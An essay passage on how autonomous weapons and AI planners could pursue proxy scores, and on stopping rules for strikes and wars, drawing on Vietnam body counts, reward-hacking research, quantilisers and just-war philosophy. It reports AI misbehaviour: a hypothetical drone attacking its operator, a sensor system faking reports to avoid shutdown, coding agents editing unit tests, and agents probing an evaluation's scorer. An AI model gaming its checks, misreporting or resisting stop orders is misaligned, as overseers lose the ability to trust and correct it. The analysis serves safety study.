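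No such simulation took place. After the story had spread, Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated, and an Air Force spokesperson also denied that the simulation had occurred. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the incident had happened as described. The fact-checkers had no details about the thought experiment's origin outside the military.

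Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The story illustrates how a patch can fail. The trainers penalized one way of silencing the operator, and the drone found another that carried no penalty. The War Zone asked why the trainers would only deduct points for attacks on friendly forces when they could have ruled such attacks out, for instance with geofencing, a software boundary on where a vehicle may operate.

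The War Zone also pointed out that it was unclear whether the drone needed human approval to fire. If it did, killing the operator would gain it nothing, because the approval would never come. The story makes sense only if the drone can fire unless the operator vetoes the strike. The drone would also have to learn that attacking its own side raised its score, either by trying it in simulation or by planning with a detailed enough model of the command system. Designers can therefore use the story to identify arrangements to avoid, but it is not evidence that any trained system has behaved like this, or of how often one would.

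### The body count in Vietnam

A real military example comes from the Vietnam War, though it did not involve a machine. The United States was trying to keep the South Vietnamese government in power, not to conquer the North, so captured ground was a poor measure of progress. The US Army counted enemy dead instead, on the theory that the other side would eventually be unable to replace its losses.

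In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, sent a questionnaire to 173 generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 64 percent completed it. Jones (2026), reviewing Kinnard's book on the results for the US Army War College, reports that 61 percent of respondents said the body counts were "often inflated". 55 percent considered the kill ratio, which compares enemy losses with one's own, a misleading way to estimate progress. One general called the scale of the false reporting a blot on the Army's honour. 68 percent said the war's objectives had been rather fuzzy or less clear than they might have been. When nobody can state the objective precisely, it is tempting to substitute a number that everyone can report.

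These were the generals' opinions, given anonymously after American combat units had left. The overall totals may not have been too high, since many communist soldiers died where the Americans and their allies couldn't count them. But the pressure to produce a total can do a lot of damage even when the total is about right.

An article in War on the Rocks, which draws on the historian Greg Daddis, disputes the idea that General Westmoreland, the US commander until 1968, was obsessed with the body count. His headquarters knew the count's limits and collected more than 180 metrics, though none sufficiently captured the war's complexity. According to the article, the worst inaccuracies arose in the field, where units relied too heavily on the count to measure success and had perverse incentives to raise it.

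A unit could raise its body count by reporting deaths that hadn't occurred, or by killing civilians and counting them as enemy dead. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division claimed 10,889 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons. Weapons carried away by retreating fighters are unlikely to account for a gap that wide. Later estimates, including one from inside the Defense Department, put civilian casualties at 5,000 to 7,000.

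Colijn and Podar imagine a surveillance system that identifies enemy positions accurately in testing but, once deployed, starts to report nonexistent positions so that nobody will shut it down for underperforming. The false reports lead to needless attacks. Like the body count, this failure depends on the system supplying the figures by which people judge it. An independent check on the figures would help in both cases, although in wartime this may require sending someone into a contested village.

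### A different goal learned in training

In goal misgeneralisation, a system performs well in training but pursues an unintended objective when conditions change. This can happen even when the scoring is entirely correct, because training covers only a limited set of cases and more than one objective can score perfectly on them.

Colijn and Podar describe a surveillance drone that is assigned to identify and track enemy movements but begins to follow humanitarian aid convoys. They don't explain why, but one possible cause is training exercises in which every column of trucks belonged to the enemy. A drone that had learned to follow columns of trucks would then score the same as one that had learned to follow the enemy, so nobody could tell from the scores which one they had trained. When aid convoys appeared, the drone that had learned to follow trucks would follow them as competently as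 it had followed the enemy.

A drone with the wrong goal can still navigate, avoid fire and keep its camera on the lead truck. If it is armed, it will also use its weapons just as skillfully. This differs from the failure of a forest-trained model that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, because that model has lost an ability and its performance may become visibly erratic.

The problem is also hard to correct, because developers who reread their scoring rule would find no mistake in it. They have to test the drone on cases where the two objectives lead to different actions, so they need to think of cases such as aid convoys beforehand. The mistakes a weapon with learned target recognition can make are mostly about what objects look like. A planner could also learn the wrong purpose for the mission, such as keeping a bridge closed for its own sake.

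It is hard to say how common this is in military systems. Colijn and Podar cite research on misgeneralisation in other settings, but all their own cases, including the drone, are hypothetical.

### Do trained agents pursue the score?

The stronger recent evidence concerns reward hacking by coding agents. Developers commonly judge these agents by unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. An agent can pass by writing correct code or by changing the test. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites recent reports of agents that modified unit tests to do better on benchmarks. It also cites ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026), a benchmark that measures language models' tendency to exploit test cases.

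*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which reviews possible safeguards for advanced AI, describes an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues on language-model agents. In one task, test-driven development, an agent writes tests first and then the code that has to pass them. The researchers used a training method that relies on approval of the agent's steps and makes no updates based on outcomes beyond a limited time horizon. Agents trained this way avoided reward hacks that take several steps to carry out. The result supports the training method, and it is also evidence that such hacks are possible.

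In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the following month that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

None of this involved a weapon, and coding agents have unusually easy access to the tests that measure them, which may be files in the same folder as the code. A loitering munition can't edit the damage assessment that analysts will make from satellite images the next morning. An AI planner in a headquarters might have access more like a coding agent's if it can write to the database that staff use to calculate its results. So the software evidence applies most directly to planners with broad computer access, and only weakly to drones with a target list.

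### Why patching may not be enough

Marklund and colleagues used a three-state model to show how rewarding a means can go wrong. In their second paper, they ask more generally whether developers could ever include enough in a score to make it safe for a very capable system to maximise.

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. Every possible outcome has a true reward *r*, between −1 and 1, which represents what the designer really wants. The designer can't write *r* down completely, so they supply a proxy *p* instead. The agent learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is "consequentialist" because it scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

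Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best average result a policy can achieve with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. The "primordial value" is the best average result from a capable agent that maximises a reward function unrelated to what anyone wants. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two baselines.

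Their main theorem says how much information the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold. In simplified notation, it is

information in *p* about *r* ≥ (1 / *a*) × *D*

Here *a* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent aiming for that exact outcome would bring it about, averaged over possible environments. *D* measures how far the safety threshold *T* is above a baseline *B*, which is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation:

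*D* = *T* log₂(*T* / *B*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*) / (1 − *B*))

The factor *D* is large when acceptable outcomes are very rare among all conceivable ones, because picking one out then takes a lot of information. The factor 1/*a* appears because the designer doesn't know which acceptable outcomes will be attainable. A proxy that identifies only one good outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy must also rank many alternatives correctly.

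If *T* is 0.5 and *B* is 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the bound then requires a proxy of at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is a small file. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers because an outcome in their model is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But *D* grows only with the logarithm of rarity, so *B* has to be extraordinarily small for the bound to reach terabytes. The alarming conclusion therefore depends heavily on how the model describes outcomes.

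A hypothetical coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software illustrates the danger. It is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A military planner scored on reducing reported ambushes on a supply road could similarly close the posts that report them.

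Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch any particular failure after identifying it, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. This supports the fourth premise of the sceptical argument, that a capable planner works around a rule that lowers its score, at least when the rule is part of the score.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions, however: the designer sets the objective once, before the agent has learned about its environment, and never revises it; the agent maximises the proxy perfectly; and what the designer wants is statistically independent of what is attainable. The most doubtful assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about the others.

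Human preferences generalise across outcomes. A commander who objects to shelling one market will object to shelling the market in the next town, and a short rule can cover both. Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The agent can then generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the attainability factor can stay just as large, because outcomes in the same group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The theorem doesn't cover rules that apply across groups, such as a general prohibition on attacking civilians, and they leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

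The theorem also supports no definite conclusion about most present systems. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with frozen parameters, and such a model doesn't explicitly maximise anything. Marklund and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish when frozen systems are safe. Their claim that the results apply to any objective from modern development pipelines therefore seems stronger than what they prove. They argue well that an extremely capable maximiser with a fixed score would be dangerous, but they don't estimate the danger from any existing weapon.

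In their model, incompetence is fairly harmless, which is also less true of weapons. A coding agent that acts at random will struggle to get a single change accepted, but an armed drone doing the same could kill someone in the first minute. The harmless uninformed policy for a drone is therefore to stay on the ground.

If a better score isn't enough, a designer can limit how hard the system pursues it. Marklund and colleagues study an agent that is penalised for moving away from the best uninformed policies, and prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, given any positive amount of information about the true reward, some combination of proxy and penalty strength gives a better result than the contemporary value. A constrained agent can therefore be useful even with a crude score. The proof doesn't provide a way to find the right proxy or penalty, and the improvement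 could be tiny.

Developers already use two methods of this kind: keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself during training, and stopping the training early. Marklund and colleagues say both limit the value a system can produce, and suggest continually updating the objective in response to feedback instead. Like other remedies that depend on asking people, this would suit an advisory system in a headquarters but not a drone without a radio link.

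### Imitating the best crews

A quantiliser limits optimisation in a way that sets an explicit bound on harm. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the risks of advanced AI. In the abstract of her paper, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she warns of a system that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

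Suppose developers record 1,000 missions flown by trained crews, rank them by a proxy score, such as the number of missile launchers destroyed, and keep the highest-scoring tenth. A system that picks one of those 100 missions at random and carries it out is a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1. If *q* were 1, the system would imitate the crews. As *q* approaches 0, its choice narrows to the highest-scoring mission that any crew flew.

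*q* limits the harm because no mission becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under pure imitation of the crews. In the example, each mission's chance rises from one in 1,000 to at most one in 100. Suppose the crews caused ten unintended civilian casualties in the 1,000 missions, or 0.01 per mission. In the worst case, all ten occurred in the top-scoring 100 missions, and the quantiliser's expected harm is 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1 casualties per mission. If the casualties were unrelated to the score, the expected harm stays at about 0.01.

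The bound holds even if nobody has defined harm in the score. A quantiliser also excludes actions that no crew would take, so it wouldn't attack its own operator unless crews sometimes did. Adding a bonus to the ordinary score for resembling the crews doesn't give the same protection. Carey shows that combining imitation and optimisation in a weighted sum can lead to arbitrarily severe losses when the score is wrong, because a large enough score can outweigh the bonus.

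Carey tested quantilisers on two simple control tasks and a pinball video game, each with a misleading score. In the pinball game, for example, an agent could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three tasks and did badly by the true measure, while the quantilisers did better. Compared with plain imitation, a quantiliser with *q* at 0.01 did clearly better on a task with a hopping robot, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game.

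The guarantee requires people to count harm separately from any unscored benefits. Suppose half of the crews' missions bring an unscored benefit of 1, such as goodwill in a village, and the other half do harm of 1.02. If the two are counted together, the average harm appears to be only 0.01. If the harmful missions have the higher scores, the quantiliser picks only those and does harm of 1.02 every time, about ten times the supposed limit of 0.1. Carey's more general formula allows for benefits of up to 1 per mission, but this raises the bound to 9.1, which is too high to be reassuring, and there is no guarantee if the benefits have no cap.

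Even the simple bound weakens quickly in use. At *q* = 0.01, it permits harm of 1 per mission, a hundred times the crews' rate. If a system quantilises three successive decisions separately at *q* = 0.1, the factors multiply, and the bound is 1,000 times the crews' rate. An armed force that flies many more missions than its crews could will also cause more total harm, even at the same rate per mission.

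*Embedded Agency* compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, where the pick is very likely to be safe. It then raises the problem of where to get a trusted distribution. For a military system, the distribution is what trained crews would do in the situation at hand. Developers have to estimate that from past missions, and missions that caused little harm over an empty desert may be a poor guide to what crews would do over a city. Crews' own reports can also be unreliable. A quantiliser that ranked Vietnam-era units by body count would have copied the units with the highest reported numbers, where false reporting and civilian deaths were probably most common.

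Limiting optimisation also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects the loss to be significant, because the limit restricts the system's planning everywhere and not only where the score is wrong, and concludes that the approach is unlikely to be worth the loss. An armed force that buys a planner to find moves its officers would never think of gets little from a quantiliser, which is designed to rule out those moves.

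Within those limits, a quantiliser avoids part of the sceptical argument. Its restraint comes from the crews, who had reasons to hold back, and the system doesn't search for ways around it. It also copies their decisions about when to stop, but the ranking can distort these. If the score is the number of launchers destroyed, the top tenth will probably include many of the missions where crews stayed longest, so the quantiliser would tend to stop later than a typical crew.

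## Stopping rules for a mission and for a war

A bomber crew may turn for home because the target is burning, fuel is low, another pass isn't worth the risk, refugees have reached the road below, or headquarters has recalled them. Crews can act on these reasons without having to list them, but an autonomous weapon or automated planner can stop for one of them only if people have turned it into a condition the system can detect.

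### Five kinds of stopping rule

A completion rule ends the use of force when the task is done, so the system has to detect the effect of its own attacks. This is often harder than detecting the target. A drone that homes in on radar emissions can treat silence as success, but the radar may be intact and silent only because its crew switched off the transmitter. The opposite error occurs when a decoy transmitter keeps broadcasting next to a destroyed radar and attracts more strikes. Some tasks, such as keeping a road closed, also have no point of completion.

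A budget rule ends the use of force after a set time or a set number of shots. Many legal proposals for autonomous weapons favour this kind of limit. The system needs only a clock or a counter, and an enemy can't easily interfere with either. But the limit doesn't depend on what is happening on the ground. A two-hour window may close with the radar still working, or stay open for ninety minutes after the first missile destroyed it. A planner also gains nothing from unused missiles, so it has a reason to fire whatever it has left in the last few minutes.

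A cost rule ends the use of force when the next step would cost more than it gains. It needs more information than any other rule, because the system must estimate the gain and the cost in the same unit before each step. If nobody has entered a cost, the system treats it as zero.

A change rule applies when the situation no longer matches the one for which the commander gave the order. Civilians may have entered the area, or the aircraft that the radar threatened may have flown home. Somebody has to anticipate each change and find a sign of it that the system can detect. Many important changes have no such sign. A ceasefire, for example, does not change how vehicles look to a heat-sensing camera.

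Under an order rule, the use of force ends when a person sends a message to stop. The system needs a working receiver and a way to recognise a genuine message, and the person needs to know when to send one. Jamming can block the message, and an enemy can forge it. It can also come too late, as in Wiener's bottle factory. A separate problem is that a planner may not obey an order that lowers its score.

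Armed forces can combine these rules, for example by having a drone attack until the radar stops transmitting, ninety minutes have passed or an operator recalls it, whichever comes first. The drone then still stops if one or two of the rules fail to trigger. The disadvantage for the commander is that a false alarm in any one rule also ends the mission.

### One radar and no damage reports

A small calculation shows how much depends on the costs people enter. Suppose a system fires missiles at a radar, each missile destroys it with probability 0.7 independently of the others, and no damage report comes back. Let the destruction of the radar be worth 1. The first missile adds 0.7. The second is useful only if the first failed, which happens three times in ten, so it adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In general, the *n*th strike adds

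0.7 × 0.3^(*n* − 1)

| Strike | Value it adds | Chance that the radar is destroyed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.210 | 91.0% |
| 3 | 0.063 | 97.3% |
| 4 | 0.019 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.006 | 99.8% |

The value each missile adds shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. If nobody has entered a cost, the system has a reason to fire until it runs out of missiles, even though the tenth would add only about 0.000014 of the radar's value. At a cost of 0.05 per missile, it stops after three, because the fourth would add less than 0.05. At a cost of 0.25, it stops after one.

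The missiles and the radar are identical in all three cases, so the costs entered determine when the strikes stop. Part of the cost is the missile's purchase price, which is easy to find. The rest has to represent things like the chance of killing a family in the house next to the antenna. Test-range data cannot show whether that chance should count as 0.02 or 0.2 of the value of a radar. The estimate does not have to be exact, however, because any cost between 0.019 and 0.063 leads to three strikes.

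How much the penalty restrains the system also depends on its size relative to the target's value. Suppose the staff decide that the radar is worth five times as much because an air raid depends on it. A penalty of 0.25 is then only 0.05 relative to the new value, and the system fires three missiles instead of one, even though each missile is as dangerous to the family as before.

With reliable damage reports, the system would stop as soon as one confirmed the radar's destruction. That would take about 1.4 missiles on average, compared with the three it fires blind when each costs 0.05. But the system stops when firing blind because each further missile is worth less than the last, and reports remove that decline. When a report confirms that the radar is still standing, the next missile is again worth 0.7, however many have already failed. The system will therefore keep firing through any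 run of failures, even when each missile costs 0.25. Four failures in a row are unlikely, with a probability of about 0.8 percent, but after them the system would have spent as much as the radar is worth and would still fire a fifth missile.

A run of failures is also evidence that the figure of 0.7 is too high. Suppose there is initially a 10 percent chance that the radar sits under concrete that no missile can break. One failure raises that chance to about 27 percent, two raise it to 55 percent and three to 80 percent. A system that updates its estimate after each failure stops after three failures if each attempt costs 0.25, and after four if each costs 0.05. A cost rule may therefore have a stopping point only if the system learns from its failures.

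### When certainty is the goal

A commander might want to avoid these numbers and tell the system to stop when it is sure that the radar is destroyed. Without damage reports, four missiles bring the probability of destruction above 99 percent, six above 99.9 percent and eight above 99.99 percent, but no number of missiles brings it to 100 percent. A planner that maximises this probability, with no penalty for further action, can always do more to raise it.

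Even after it runs out of missiles, a planner can keep raising its confidence that the strike succeeded. It can send a drone to photograph the site, send a second in case camouflage made the first one's images misleading, and then request fire from a neighbouring battery. If its task is to keep the radar out of action, it also has a reason to attack the spare-parts depot and the repair crew. Nick Bostrom makes the general point in *Superintelligence* (2014) using a machine that must make a fixed number of paperclips. A reasonable machine never assigns a probability of exactly zero to having miscounted, so it can always improve its chances by checking again.

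The usual remedy is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing system with a 99 percent confidence threshold fires four missiles and stops, because its objective gives no credit for confidence above the threshold. This prevents the endless pursuit of certainty without requiring anyone to assign a penalty to each strike.

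Somebody still has to choose the threshold, which involves the same judgement as choosing a cost. Reaching 99 percent takes four missiles instead of the two needed for 90 percent, and the extra two could hit the house next to the antenna. A system that only satisfices also treats every way of reaching the threshold as equally good, so it has no basis for choosing four missiles over one enormous bomb that may also reach 99 percent but would flatten the village along with the radar.

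Some thresholds are also unreachable. If there is a 10 percent chance that the concrete is unbreakable and the system gets no damage reports, its confidence can never rise above 90 percent, so a system that stops only at 99 percent keeps firing until it runs out of ammunition. A penalty of 0.05 per strike would have stopped it after three. Confidence can also fall after the threshold is reached. If the enemy might repair the radar within a week, the system's estimate will eventually drop below the threshold, and it will resume firing at a radar that may still be destroyed.

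Governments can make the same mistake with whole wars. *Unsatisfying Wars* (Blum and Luban, 2014) begins with President George W. Bush's 2001 pledge that the war on terror would not end until every terrorist group of global reach had been "found, stopped and defeated". Blum and Luban argue that states have no right to keep fighting until their risk is close to zero, because military force usually reduces a state's risk by shifting it to other people, many of them innocent. A state under attack can repel the attackers, deter them from trying again, force them to surrender, disarm them or replace their government. Roughly speaking, each aim leaves less risk than the one before and takes more violence.

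Blum and Luban therefore propose a threshold, a level of risk that every state must accept. Once a state has reached that level, it may not raise other people's risk above it to push its own risk below it. As a rough check, they compare threats from abroad with dangers such as crime and disease. If the public demands far stricter protection from foreign enemies than from these dangers, it is probably overvaluing the foreign threat. They accept that risks are hard to estimate and that some difference in tolerance can be rational. But unlike the 99 percent rule, their threshold depends on what people on the other side have to bear.

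### Giving up the object

A stopping rule based on the effort a whole war requires is at least as old as Clausewitz. In the second chapter of *On War*, he argues that the value of the political object determines how much people should sacrifice for it, and for how long. Once the necessary effort exceeds that value, "the object must be given up, and peace will be the result". He adds that a low probability of success can move a side towards peace. A war can therefore end while both armies can still fight, and he says many have.

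Clausewitz's example is the Seven Years' War. Frederick the Great was never strong enough to overthrow Austria, but he conserved his forces for seven years until the allied powers saw that the war was taking far more effort than they had expected, and they made peace. As Frederick did, an opponent can exploit a rule to stop fighting when the object is no longer worth the effort. A weak state that cannot defeat a strong one can prolong the war until the strong state reaches that point. Clausewitz calls this wearing out the enemy and thinks it covers most cases in which the weak resist the strong.

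The value of a war's political object is less stable than the value of a radar over an afternoon. Clausewitz notes that political aims change greatly during a war, and may end up completely different, because results and expectations influence them. A government that revises its aims after every battle can therefore always find one that is still worth the effort.

His rule is also ambiguous about past effort. He tells governments to consider both the effort they have already made and the effort still required, but he doesn't say how to combine them. Suppose the object is worth 100 units of effort, the war has already taken 90 and victory would take another 20. If the government counts all 110, it should stop, because the total exceeds the value of the object. If it counts only the remaining 20, it should continue. Philosophers of war have argued for much of the past two decades about which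 calculation is right when the losses are human lives.

### Whether past deaths count

Two of those philosophers, Darrel Moellendorf and David Rodin, began writing independently in 2008 about when a war must morally end. Moellendorf (2015), in *Ending Wars*, imagines a just cause that is worth at most 10,000 deaths. Through bad luck, 10,000 people have died when the war is 90 percent complete, and victory would take another 1,000 lives. He argues that the war must end, since the cause hasn't become worth more deaths merely because it proved harder to achieve. This is a budget rule counted in deaths instead of minutes or missiles.

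*Ending War* (Rodin 2011) describes a similar case, in which the limit is 1,000 deaths. After 500 people have died with little or no progress, a new estimate is that achieving the aim will take 700 more deaths. Continuing would bring the total to 1,200, which is disproportionate, so it is wrong. But stopping would mean that 500 people died for nothing, even though the aim is as important as ever and 700 deaths would have been acceptable at the start. Rodin thinks the government does wrong either way, and that continuing is arguably the lesser wrong. He compares the government to a squatter who knocks over a candle and sets fire to the house he is occupying. The squatter shouldn't be there, but he must stay and put out the fire.

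Moellendorf rejects this idea of an unavoidable wrong, using an example that Rodin proposed. A man dangles someone from a window to terrify him, then repents but isn't strong enough to pull his victim back in. He must not let go. Moellendorf argues that holding on then becomes part of a rescue, which isn't wrong at all. He thinks a war that was unjust to start can likewise become just to continue if its cause or circumstances change.

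He objects mainly that counting only future deaths provides no stopping point. If the remaining benefit always seems to justify the next round of killing, a government can keep going while the total grows without limit. The radar system with reliable damage reports and a fixed estimate of 0.7 behaves this way. Rodin also considers an unmodified forward-looking rule far too permissive, and suggests that governments should need much stronger evidence for a revised estimate than for the original one, since they have already been wrong once. He adds that avoiding defeat becomes a war aim as soon as a war starts, because defeat is itself harmful. A government should therefore count the possible harm of losing before it begins a war.

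A simple formula places the main positions on a single scale. Uzan (2020), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, writes it as

remaining budget = original budget − (*x* × lives already lost)

Suppose the budget is 10,000 deaths and 10,000 people have already died. Moellendorf's position sets *x* at 100 percent, which allows no more deaths, while Rodin's sets it at 0, which allows another 10,000. At 80 percent, the government could cause 2,000 more. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has defended a negative *x*, arguing that victory partly redeems earlier deaths, but he holds that this can justify killing only people who have made themselves liable to attack.

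Lazar (2018), in *Moral Sunk Costs*, defends a position between setting a strict budget of deaths and counting only future deaths. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pulls an unreliable lever. If the lever fails, the trolley kills one other person and comes round again. He assumes that saving five people justifies one death and no more. Suppose the lever works 99.9 percent of the time but fails on the first pull. A strict budget is then exhausted, so nobody may pull the lever again, although doing so would almost certainly save five lives. Counting only future deaths permits too much. If the lever works half the time, it allows another pull after every failure, however many people have already died. Lazar suggests that each failure weakens the reasons to continue, but only down to a lower limit. A small risk for a great benefit therefore always remains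 acceptable, while a large risk eventually becomes unacceptable.

Uzan replies that the danger of endless repetition is mostly theoretical. With a lever that works half the time, the chance of 100 failures in a row is about one in 10^30, and the expected number of deaths is only one. If the lever works 10 percent of the time, the expected number rises to nine, and someone who counts correctly will never pull it. He thinks the real danger is leaders who overestimate their chances. A budget doesn't prevent that, because leaders can declare at the start that the cause is worth almost any sacrifice.

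The lever's odds are known and fixed, but a military offensive's are not. Uzan's defence is therefore convincing only if the people in charge treat repeated failure as evidence that their chances were never good, as the radar system did when it allowed for concrete. This makes a budget attractive as a practical rule, even if Lazar is right about the ethics, because a budget needs an honest estimate only once, before anyone has died. A forward-looking rule needs one at every stage, including when the people making the estimate have most to lose from it.

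### Why governments fight on

Political scientists have studied when wars actually end, and many treat war as a form of bargaining. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight to the finish, state A will win with probability 0.6, and each side will lose 10 through the fighting itself. A can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting.

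James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses this reasoning to ask why states fight when a better deal must exist. One answer is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, A will hold out for 70 and B for 50, which adds up to more than the territory is worth. Another answer is that the two sides may agree on the odds but be unable to trust each other to keep the deal, for example because one side is growing stronger and could soon demand more.

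Fearon was mainly explaining why wars start, but others have applied the same logic to how they end. Battles give both sides information that neither could credibly convey in talks. When A's estimate has fallen to 0.65 and B's to 0.45, their demands are 55 and 35, and a deal becomes possible. Clausewitz had already made a similar argument, that each side's motives for peace depend on its chances and its costs, and that the terms favour the side less eager to settle.

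Leaders make these decisions, however, and the consequences for a leader can differ greatly from those for the country. Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that leaders of partly repressive regimes risk exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat. A poor settlement is hardly better for them personally than a catastrophe, so they have a reason to fight on in the hope of a large victory. His main example is Germany in the First World War, whose leaders demanded more as their prospects got worse, when Clausewitz's rule would have had them demand less.

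In *Every War Must End* (1971), Fred Iklé, who later became a senior Pentagon official, found that governments plan the opening operations of a war in great detail but give little thought to how those operations will lead to an acceptable peace. Japan's leaders, for example, prepared the attack on Pearl Harbor meticulously but had only vague ideas of how the war would end. Once the fighting has begun, officials who propose a settlement may face accusations of treason. Heavy losses don't always bring peace closer either, because a government that has suffered them may insist on terms that seem to justify them.

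It can also be hard to tell whether a war is over. According to Blank and Richemond-Barak's *From Treaties to Tweets*, international law offers little guidance on how conflicts end and doesn't require the parties to end them. Governments have increasingly replaced peace treaties with informal announcements, and some of the fighting often continues afterward. In conflicts with terrorist groups, the usual signs may mislead, because a quiet period can mean that a group is waiting for a better moment and a spectacular attack can mean that it is close to collapse. Blank and Richemond-Barak recommend bringing back some formality, though they don't expect this to end wars by itself.

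Formality also helps machines, because a ceasefire that starts at a stated hour and covers a stated area can serve as a change rule or trigger an order. A president's remark that the war is essentially over can't do either until somebody decides what it means for each system in the field. Ending a war also involves promises to the enemy. Moellendorf cites the seventeenth-century jurist Grotius, who argued that such promises are binding because there would otherwise be no hope of peace. If a loitering munition strikes an hour after the ceasefire begins, the other side will probably take it as a broken promise, whatever the government intended.

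### Wars that cost their makers little

Autonomous weapons could weaken any stopping rule based on the costs of war. In *The Challenge of Autonomous Weapons for War Termination*, Tragbar assumes for the sake of argument that their precise targeting makes war "cleaner". She starts from Moellendorf's principle that a war must end when its expected moral costs disproportionately outweigh its aims. She argues that if machines do the fighting and few people die, attention shifts over time from moral costs to material ones. The war becomes a technological war of attrition, and its end depends on who can still obtain and afford the weapons. She concludes that perhaps only economically strong states will be able to fight clean wars.

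The bargaining model gives her prediction some support. If the cost of fighting falls from 10 to 2 on each side, the range of settlements that both prefer to war shrinks from 50–70 to 58–62. The two sides could then overestimate their chances by at most a combined 4 percentage points and still reach a deal, down from 20.

A war that does little moral harm may still have a point at which it morally must end. Moellendorf discusses a war that is half over after causing only 20 percent of its permitted deaths, with no reason to expect the second half to be harder. If the limit is 10,000 deaths, 2,000 people have died and victory should take about 2,000 more. A strategy that killed another 8,000 would stay within the limit, but 6,000 of those deaths would be unnecessary and therefore wrong. Proportionality is only one condition of a just war, and necessity applies however few people have died.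 If negotiations would now achieve the aim, even one more death is unjustified. The war must also still have a just cause and a reasonable chance of success.

This is a strong reply to Tragbar if her claim is about what morality requires. A cleaner war is less bad, and the reasons to end it remain. The reply is weaker against her prediction about what governments will do, because they will act on those reasons only if somebody notices that a death was unnecessary and cares about it. *Make Them Rare or Make Them Care* describes an autonomous weapon that hits a military target and kills five civilians. The machine has no moral emotions, so the moral burden falls only on the dead and their families. The paper considers this unjust because those responsible for unjust harm should share the burden. A pilot who has killed five civilians may refuse to fly the next mission, or may talk about the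 deaths at home.

Tragbar presents an argument but no evidence from actual wars, and autonomous weapons could also have the opposite effect. Wood (2022) argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* that these weapons give states alternatives to war and so ways to avoid future conflict. His argument is about how wars start. A state that uses drones for limited strikes instead of invading may well cause less harm, but the strikes can continue for years without anyone having to decide when to stop.

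### Who can tell that the end is met

In a single strike, there may be nobody on the scene who holds the goal it serves. The system uses a cost of 0.05 or a threshold of 99 percent in place of the judgement of whoever entered it. A commander knows what the radar mission is for and can cancel it if the aircraft turn back. Only the government can decide that the war is no longer worth fighting, and as Goemans shows, its leaders may have goals of their own.

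The people under attack also have a claim on that decision. *Two Conceptions of the Proportionality Budget for Jus Ex Bello* (Moellendorf, 2023) compares two ways of setting a budget of permissible deaths. One balances the total good against the total harm. The other requires a principle that could be justified to the people who might suffer and die. Moellendorf argues that the second permits less harm, both at the start of a war and when deciding whether to continue it. A cost per strike could reflect such a principle, but only if the people who set the cost had applied the principle first.

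A decision at the top to stop fighting doesn't automatically reach the lower levels. After a ceasefire, a completion rule will keep the system attacking a radar that still works, and so will a cost rule unless someone changes the numbers in it. The system will stop if its time runs out, if someone has given it a way to detect the ceasefire, or if it receives an order to stop.

The third premise of the sceptical argument, that any rule people add is either another proxy goal or a price, is true of three of the five kinds of rule. Completion and change rules rely on proxies such as radio silence, and a cost rule is a price. A budget of ninety minutes is neither, because it doesn't stand in for victory or for the safety of the family next door, and no target is valuable enough to extend it. An order doesn't fit the premise either, because the person who sends it judges whether the end has come,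 and the system only has to recognise the message.

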